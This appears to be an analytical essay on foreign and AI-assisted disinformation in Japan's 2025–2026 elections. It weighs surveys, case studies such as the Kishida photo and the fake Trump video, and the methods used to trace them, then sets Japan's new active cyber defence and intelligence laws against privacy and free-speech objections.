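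The largest audience was for a Liberal Democratic Party video on YouTube, which passed 100 million views in a short time, according to JCA-NET's *Views on the February 2026 House of Representatives Election and Social Media* (2026), written by the board of a Japanese civil-society network. Many of those must have been repeat views, since the number is not far below Japan's entire population. The known audience for the post about Takaichi and the cult was about a hundred thousand times smaller. JCA-NET was worried about domestic manipulation of opinion.

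In its *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), GMO Brand Security, which protects companies against impersonation, tried to measure AI content more widely with the AI company NABLAS. The two companies searched X, Facebook and TikTok for 1,391 terms, such as the names of parties and candidates, and collected 3,518,661 posts, images and videos, including reposts, between 27 January and 7 February. They detected no marked rise in AI fakes during the campaign. However, the share of content with a visible generative-AI watermark grew by up to 1.46 times, and posts with AI-made images or video tended to spread more readily on X and Facebook.

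Neither result is as firm as the size of the dataset suggests. The companies admit that outsiders cannot reliably recognise AI fakes with current technology, and that the most accurate sign is a visible watermark, which anyone trying to deceive voters would remove. The figure of 1.46 is also a maximum, because the companies chose the two dates between which the share grew most. The survey left out YouTube, where the AI grandmothers and the party's own video drew their audiences. The survey gives some reason to doubt that openly AI-made fakes flooded the campaign on the platforms it covered, but it could easily have missed a careful foreign operation.

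Many voters encountered false information, whatever its origin. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University surveyed voters online from the night of the election until 10 February. According to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026), 921 of the 1,793 people who gave valid answers had seen or heard at least one of five confirmed false claims. About 80 per cent of those 921, or roughly four in ten of all valid respondents, believed what they had seen or heard. Ogasawara thought there was more false information than television and other news media could respond to.

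This supports part of Osawa's argument, because it suggests there is a good chance that Japanese voters will believe a false story that reaches them. But the survey measured only belief, which may not change a person's vote if the false claim is about a politician they were never going to support. It also does not show that any of the five claims came from abroad or were made with AI.

### How far Japan is protected

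Two days before the 2025 election, Yusuke Ishikawa, a research fellow at a Tokyo think tank, cautioned against overestimating the effects of possible foreign manipulation, and said recent studies had given the same warning. His remarks appear in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Yusuke Ishikawa commented on foreign interference in Japanese election for Japan Times*. He still recommended fact-checking, media literacy and considering legal measures.

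*Disinformation in Japan and how to deal with it*, published by the same think tank, the Institute of Geoeconomics, in November 2024, attributes the small effect of foreign disinformation in Japan to a stable democracy, fairly small policy differences between the parties and high trust in the media. In one survey, 67 per cent of liberals and 69 per cent of conservatives trusted the media, so no large political camp had turned away from the mainstream press. The chapter cites several Japanese specialists who thought foreign campaigns had been limited. One of them, Kawaguchi, said there was no evidence that a foreign power had run a large online disinformation campaign during a Japanese election. He is apparently the Takahisa Kawaguchi who is a member of Osawa's project.

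That judgement came before the two elections discussed here, and the chapter gives reasons to expect the protection to weaken. Trust in the media was 81 per cent among people over 60 but 56 per cent among those under 39. About 26 per cent of Japanese respondents said they checked the credibility of information they doubted, compared with 50 per cent of Americans.

The chapter's main case also shows that Japan's elections were never free of disinformation. During the 2018 race for governor of Okinawa, a website with an official-sounding name rose to the top of search results and published attacks on Denny Tamaki, the candidate who went on to win. The site reached people without AI, and apparently without the help of a foreign state. It carried no advertisements, so its purpose was probably political, and its registration gave an address in Tokyo. The *Okinawa Times* collected 65 claims that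 it could not verify and printed only two, because checking took so much work.

Jacob Shapiro also thinks people often overstate the impact of online influence campaigns, according to *Disinformation* (2025), a summary of his talk by the British research centre CREST. He saw little evidence that the campaigns had major effects or that language models were amplifying propaganda. But an announcement by Waseda University in March 2025 reported that narratives from authoritarian states widely persuade Japanese people. Both can be true, because a narrative may persuade the people who read it and still reach too few people to affect an election.

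### Trust, and the cost of warning people

Kazuki Ichida (2024) objects that warnings can help the attacker. In *Challenges in Measures against Digital Influence Operations*, he argues that China, Russia and Iran mainly want to widen the polarisation and distrust that already exist in a country, and that disinformation is only one way to do it. Governments can act against an operation that a foreign state runs itself or orders from others. They can do far less when the foreign state encourages a domestic movement or simply expresses support for one, because the people involved are citizens exercising free speech. His example is the 2020 US presidential election. The authorities had some success in deterring Chinese and Russian operations against it, but domestic groups such as QAnon, a conspiracy movement, attacked the Capitol the following January.

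Osawa also mentions QAnon, but he attributes the rise of such conspiracy theorists to Russian disinformation about postal voting and vote counting. Ichida thinks foreign interference played a part but did not cause the divisions by itself. He cites a review by Li Qian Tay and colleagues, who found that some researchers treat misinformation as a cause of social distrust, others as a result of it, and others as both. If distrust comes first, removing foreign accounts will leave most of Japan's problem in place.

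Citing American research, Ichida says that indiscriminate warnings about disinformation reduce people's satisfaction with democracy and the press. He compares this with "perception hacking", in which people become suspicious of all information simply because they learn that influence operations are taking place. Attackers have tried to cause this suspicion by publicising operations they never carried out. He adds that companies selling protection against disinformation have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, and that alarm makes the public more willing to accept regulation that may lead to censorship.

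Osawa's public work is open to this criticism. After the US and Romanian presidential elections of 2024, he answered many media enquiries through interviews, newspaper articles and broadcasts. The Nakasone Peace Institute told the Foreign Ministry that this had helped the public understand that foreign information warfare was happening in Japan's digital space. If Ichida is right, that knowledge could itself make people more distrustful. Much of what Osawa says is not indiscriminate, because he describes particular methods and cases. His claim about African-American turnout is more open to the criticism, because he tells the public that a foreign state changed voting behaviour without showing that it did. The institute has at least listened to the objection, as it hosted Ichida for a webinar on alternative views of cognitive warfare in September 2025 (*2025年度(令和7年度)事業報告*).

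Osawa's defenders can reply that a campaign may do harm without changing any votes. If enough people believe that officials miscounted the ballots or that foreign bots swung the election, the losing side may refuse to accept the result. Takaichi's office took this view after the 2026 election, when it described suspicious foreign accounts as a threat to the foundations of democracy. AI may add to the problem by making people doubt genuine recordings. During the same campaign, a candidate posted real footage of a large crowd at his rally, and X's chatbot Grok flagged it as AI-generated. Such doubt also lets a politician caught on video claim that the video is fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

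This reply is plausible, but it does not weaken Ichida's objection, since he also thinks the main damage is distrust. It makes the accuracy of each warning more important. Voters can judge the danger if they are told that 35 accounts attacked the prime minister and that one of the posts had about 1,000 views, but not if they are told only that China is manipulating the election. The Japanese studies also do not show how much trust, if any, these campaigns have destroyed. To measure that, researchers would have to question the same voters before and after an election and record what foreign material they saw, as Eady and colleagues did in the United States.

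## How such operations can be detected and traced

According to the Nakasone Peace Institute's summary of Osawa's July 2024 talk, analysts looking for an influence operation should start by learning which narratives the attacker promotes. They should also watch current topics that could feed those narratives, follow the tools and routes by which stories spread, and compare this material with reports of cyberattacks. For example, the narrative might be that Japan pays for America's wars, and Tokyo might be about to host a conference on Ukraine. An analyst would search for posts about Ukraine and Japanese taxes in the weeks beforehand, identify the accounts that posted them first and spread them furthest, and check whether hackers attacked Japanese websites on the same days.

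This saves much searching, but an analyst who looks for stories that fit a known narrative around dates chosen in advance will probably find some even if no foreign state was involved.

### The Kishida photograph

Osawa applied the method to a conference on Ukraine's reconstruction that Tokyo hosted on 19 February 2024. In his article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, he describes two false stories that spread on X beforehand. One used a composite photo of Prime Minister Kishida and Victoria Nuland, a senior US State Department official, to claim that she had pressed him for more money for Ukraine. It spread rapidly on 13 and 14 February and drew 700,000 views. The other claimed that President Biden had ordered Kishida to spend 50 trillion yen on Ukraine and that this would raise Japanese taxes. It appeared around the end of January and spread quickly on 11 and 12 February.

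On the day of the conference, DDoS attacks hit the websites of the House of Representatives, two industry associations and several large companies. Osawa writes that the pro-Russian hacker group NoName057 claimed responsibility, but he dates its statement to 13 February, six days before the attacks. Either the date is wrong or the statement referred to something else.

Osawa acknowledges that nobody has established whether Russia or pro-Russian groups were behind the two stories, but says the timeline "strongly suggests" that they were aimed at the conference. The hackers' statement does not settle who was behind the stories, because it covers only the attacks on websites. Japanese taxpayers who resented the cost of supporting Ukraine also had good reason to share both stories that week.

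The photo is also weak evidence about generative AI. Osawa calls it a composite but does not say it was made with AI, and ordinary image editing would have been enough. It reached far more people than the campaigns against Takaichi did. Investigators had better evidence of a Chinese connection in those campaigns, but they often counted fewer than a thousand views. Few of the Japanese cases have good evidence of both reach and origin.

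### The Trump video

The other main case does involve AI. Slides that the Nakasone Peace Institute prepared for the Foreign Ministry trace a fake video in which Donald Trump, then a former president, appears to say that he had expected more of Kishida, but that Kishida had turned out to be a puppet of the globalists.

| Date in 2024 | Spread of the video |
|---|---|
| 29 April | First post on X, from an account opened in 2013 with 18,000 followers |
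| 5 May | Post on Instagram, from an account opened that January; other users spread this version |
| 6 May | First wave on X, led by an account with 96,000 followers |
| 11 June | Surge to 3,700 posts on X, just before the G7 summit in Italy |
| 12 June | Report by the broadcaster NHK |

The slides say the video was spread deliberately, apparently to coincide with the summit. But the video was six weeks old when it surged and had already been through one wave of sharing. The summit may explain why people shared it again, but it is weak evidence of who made the video or why. NHK's report did not cause the surge, since it came a day later. An organised group could have revived the video, or Kishida's critics could have done so when his trip put him back in the news.

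The evidence from the accounts is inconclusive. The three X accounts that the slides single out dated from 2013, 2016 and 2019, so nobody had set them up for this summit, although operators do buy or cultivate old accounts. The Instagram account was only a few months old, which is a little more suspicious. Better evidence would be a group of accounts that posted the video within minutes of one another and had done the same with other stories. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute's report to the ministry, the project team planned to examine whether bots or influencers had spread such items, but the slides include no finding on this for the video.

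Ordinary users make tracing harder still. DFRLab's *Foreign narratives proliferate among Japanese X communities* (2024), a network analysis by the Atlantic Council's disinformation researchers, found that some key users, such as the Chinese consul general in Osaka, led their own communities on X, but that the larger communities consisted of active independent users. Osawa's project describes how a foreign state can take advantage of this by picking out real posts by Japanese people that suit its aims and spreading them further. The author of such a post is sincere and may not know that a foreign state is spreading it, so investigating the author would reveal nothing.

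### How much timing can prove

A close match in timing can be strong evidence that an attack caused an outage. During the same G7 summit, the system that verifies the Japanese government's digital signatures failed at 16:17 on 14 June 2024 and recovered at 05:08 the next morning. An outside specialist had observed an attack on the system's domain that began at 16:17 and continued intermittently until 05:10. The attackers requested huge numbers of non-existent addresses, which overloads the server that directs traffic to a site. The Digital Agency announced no cause, but the timing makes Osawa's explanation that the attack caused the outage convincing.

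It does not identify the attackers. Osawa thinks they were retaliating for Japan's support for using frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine, and he again bases this on the date. As with the false stories, the dates match only to within a few days. If Japan had ten important diplomatic events a year, evenly spaced, about one in five unrelated stories would fall in the week before one of them by chance, and Japan probably has more than ten.

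When the project team planned its study of Russian narratives in November 2024, it decided to look for disinformation around the Ukraine conference, the G7 summit and the September anniversary of Japan's defeat. To show that false stories cluster around such events, the team would also have to run the same searches for ordinary weeks and compare the results.

### Fake news sites

Websites often leave more useful traces than posts do. Osawa's project studied 14 fake news sites that it says China runs in Japan. The headline of a November 2024 *Yomiuri Shimbun* article to which he contributed put the number at 20. The institute reported that the sites had published seven times as many articles as in the previous year, that several carried similar articles, and that they spread disinformation about the United States and its military.

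The project also found similarities between articles on the Chinese sites and on Euromore, a site that Russian intelligence reportedly runs. The institute told the ministry that it had discovered cooperation between China and Russia in spreading disinformation, but the evidence does not establish this, because one site may have copied the other or both may have translated the same source. Publication times would help to show which site copied the other, and shared servers or advertising accounts would be much better evidence of a common operator.

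In *How Web Network Investigations Improve Threat-Level and Attribution Assessments of Influence Operations*, Kazuki Ichida recommends comparing the public traces that websites leave: domain registrations, hosting, security certificates, advertising identifiers, site-building habits, and archived pages. Advertising accounts and contracts may also show who is paying. On social media, by contrast, pseudonyms hide the operator, and when a platform deletes an account, the evidence usually disappears with it.

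Osawa's study covers 827 reports on influence operations. It extends his earlier review of 507 Western reports, in which he complained that analysts neglect money and amplification networks. An organisation that uses language models for research scored each report from 1 to 5 on how fully it described the threat and who was behind it. The average was 3.38 for the threat and 2.88 for attribution, and 300 reports did not mention funding. Reports that concentrated on websites averaged 3.37 for attribution. In 48 per cent of them, the attribution score was at least as high as the threat score, compared with 35 per cent of reports that concentrated on social media.

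These scores measure how much information a report contains, not whether it is accurate. Ichida also warns that a few technically strong organisations do most of the website investigations, so the scores may reflect their skill more than the method. He counts it as a success that the French agency VIGINUM traced the Doppelganger sites to two named Russian companies in 2023. Yet in Newsweek Japan he cites a Nordic government agency's finding that the Russians involved did not see Doppelganger as an operation, and that outside analysts had pieced it together from what they could see. Both findings may be true, since investigators can identify the right companies and still misunderstand how those companies organise their work.

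Japan has done very little to detect and trace influence operations. Of the 50 Japanese reports in the study, 44 were policy recommendations, surveys, white papers and similar documents. Five investigated social media posts, and one, from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, dealt with networks of fake Chinese news sites. Ichida suggests, as the easiest first step, keeping a continuous record of suspicious Japanese-language sites, including their registrations and how they were built. Investigators could later use the record to identify networks.

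### Small teams and large datasets

Osawa's project had four analysts, who together spent about 440 hours on social media data in fiscal 2024, less than a quarter of one full-time job. At ten seconds a post, they could have read about 158,000 posts if they had done nothing else. The institute admitted that finding disinformation among so many posts was not easy, because false claims tend to be mixed with true ones. The team could not afford video search and planned to look for published examples through desk research instead, so it would probably have missed an AI video that nobody else had noticed.

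AI can do some of the reading. The Japanese company Sakana AI worked with the *Yomiuri Shimbun* on 1.1 million posts to study Chinese criticism of Japan after Takaichi's remarks in November 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan (Sakana AI, 2026). Three language models searched the posts for narratives. The system linked one post, which called on Takaichi to withdraw her mistaken remarks, to the narrative that Japan was interfering in Taiwan and in China's internal affairs. A search for the word "Taiwan" would have missed that post. The system then generated hypotheses and displayed its reasoning and data so that analysts could reject weak hypotheses.

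One of the remaining hypotheses was that China had agreed on a unified line before it began criticising Japan on a large scale. According to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, the *Yomiuri* found that the campaign began six days after Takaichi spoke. That delay would fit officials agreeing on a message, but also a quarrel that grew over the week. The software makes Osawa's method much faster but does not remove its main weakness, which is inferring a government's decision from the timing of events.

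In January 2026 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletter reported a study in which chatbots such as ChatGPT often failed to identify videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as AI-generated once the watermark had been removed. Analysts would therefore do better to trace how a suspicious video spread than to rely on a chatbot to check whether it is real.

Exposing hidden networks seems to have had some effect. Japan Nexus Intelligence and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that in 2025 Chinese state media and diplomatic accounts stepped up efforts to discredit Japan as a security partner in the Indo-Pacific. They write that China increasingly prefers these official channels, partly because researchers and platforms have made its hidden networks less reliable. Official accounts don't need to be traced, but a government can't do much about open propaganda except answer it.

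### Active cyber defence and the new laws

Osawa wants the state to do much more of this work. In his paper on the security strategy, Osawa describes active cyber defence as a cycle that must run day and night:

1. Collect data on attacks by intercepting communications and aggregating metadata, the technical records of where a message came from and went.
2. Analyse the data to identify the attackers.
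3. Assess the situation and choose a technical and political response.
4. Carry out the response to reduce the damage.

Osawa presents this as an answer to both cyberattacks and information warfare, but it suits cyberattacks far better. In a DDoS attack, traffic data can lead to the machines that send the requests, and the authorities can then block or disable them. The Nuland photo, by contrast, was public from the start, and X held the information that might have identified the person who posted it, such as login records.

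Japan's legislation has the same limit. In May 2025 the Diet passed laws that introduce active cyber defence in stages up to 2027. Under the supervision of an independent commission, the government may collect communications data that crosses Japan's borders and analyse technical details such as IP addresses, but not the body of a message. The police and the Self-Defense Forces may enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. The laws protect important computer systems from intrusion and disruption, so they cover the hacking part of what Osawa calls information-manipulation cyberattacks, but not false stories posted from ordinary social media accounts.

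A law passed on 27 May 2026 creates a National Intelligence Council and turns the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office into a National Intelligence Bureau, which will collect and coordinate information from the police and the foreign and defence ministries, among others. This may partly address Osawa's complaint that separate authorities handle cyber and cognitive warfare. However, Ushiwaka, at the Defence Ministry's research institute, writes that the bureau's relationship with the ministry's own information warfare unit still needs to be worked out, and that Japan has been slow to pass a comprehensive law on disinformation.

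Ushiwaka worries more about trust. In a 2023 OECD survey, only 33.6 per cent of Japanese respondents trusted their central government. If officials blame a foreign state but keep the evidence secret, many people may not believe them, so he recommends regular cooperation with independent fact-checkers and allied countries. Tsuda reports that Osawa advises Japan to identify attackers and expose their campaigns. Exposure helps only if people believe it, and evidence from public websites is easier to publish than intercepted communications.

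### Objections on privacy and speech

The Japanese civil-society network JCA-NET opposes stronger internet surveillance and the creation of spy agencies. Lahmann, Custers and Scott make a more detailed case under European law in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025). A system meant to recognise hostile accounts must also process data about everyone else to learn how they differ. It will also make mistakes, including flagging innocent people as hostile.

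Even an accurate detector could wrongly flag many innocent accounts. X has about 68 million monthly users in Japan. Suppose that foreign operators run 10,000 accounts and that a detector judges 99 per cent of all accounts correctly. It would catch 9,900 of the operators' accounts but also flag about 680,000 others, so nearly 99 of every 100 flagged accounts would be innocent. Investigators could use such a list as a starting point, but it would be indefensible to suspend people just because they appear on it.

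Lahmann and colleagues point out that under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may not restrict information merely because it is false. It must show a more specific danger, such as a threat to national security. People also have a right to read foreign sources, including bad ones. The researchers argue that even a system that only monitors affects these rights, since officials who receive an alert will be tempted to act on it, and people who fear being wrong may stop speaking. Because evidence of harm from influence campaigns is inconclusive, they think a state could justify such measures only as a precaution, with a clear legal basis and strict proportionality.

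European law doesn't bind Japan, but Japan's constitution also protects free expression and the secrecy of communications. The objection is strongest against automatically removing posts or punishing people for posting them, which Osawa does not propose in these works. It is much weaker against tracing fake news sites through public records. Its strength against his call to intercept communications is somewhere in between, and the 2025 laws partly address it by excluding the content of messages.

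Labels on AI-made content are a milder measure, since they leave the content online. Yuya Shibuya's laboratory at the University of Tokyo tested them on 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia. The researchers used a commercial AI tool to make videos from four fact-checked articles that contained misinformation and four that did not. One group saw a small TikTok-style label inside the video, another read a prominent message beforehand saying that AI had made it, and a control group got no warning. Participants then rated each video's accuracy on a seven-point scale.

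The small label did not change the accuracy ratings, but it made people slightly more likely to choose the undecided answer, by 2.18 percentage points. The prominent message lowered the ratings. Neither warning made people better at telling true videos from false ones. AI had made the accurate videos too, so labelling a video as AI-made gave no information about whether its content was true. Lower ratings without better discernment lend some support to Ichida's fear that general warnings spread distrust. The researchers did not test what happens when people see such warnings every day.

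Labels could instead identify who published something. At the March 2025 forum where Osawa spoke, Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University described Originator Profile, a system that attaches the publisher's identity to online content and has a third party certify it. Kurosaka is secretary-general of the association that develops the system, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Originator Profile could help readers recognise a fake site posing as a Japanese newspaper, but it would have done little against the Trump video, which spread through personal accounts whose followers were willing to share it without a certified publisher.
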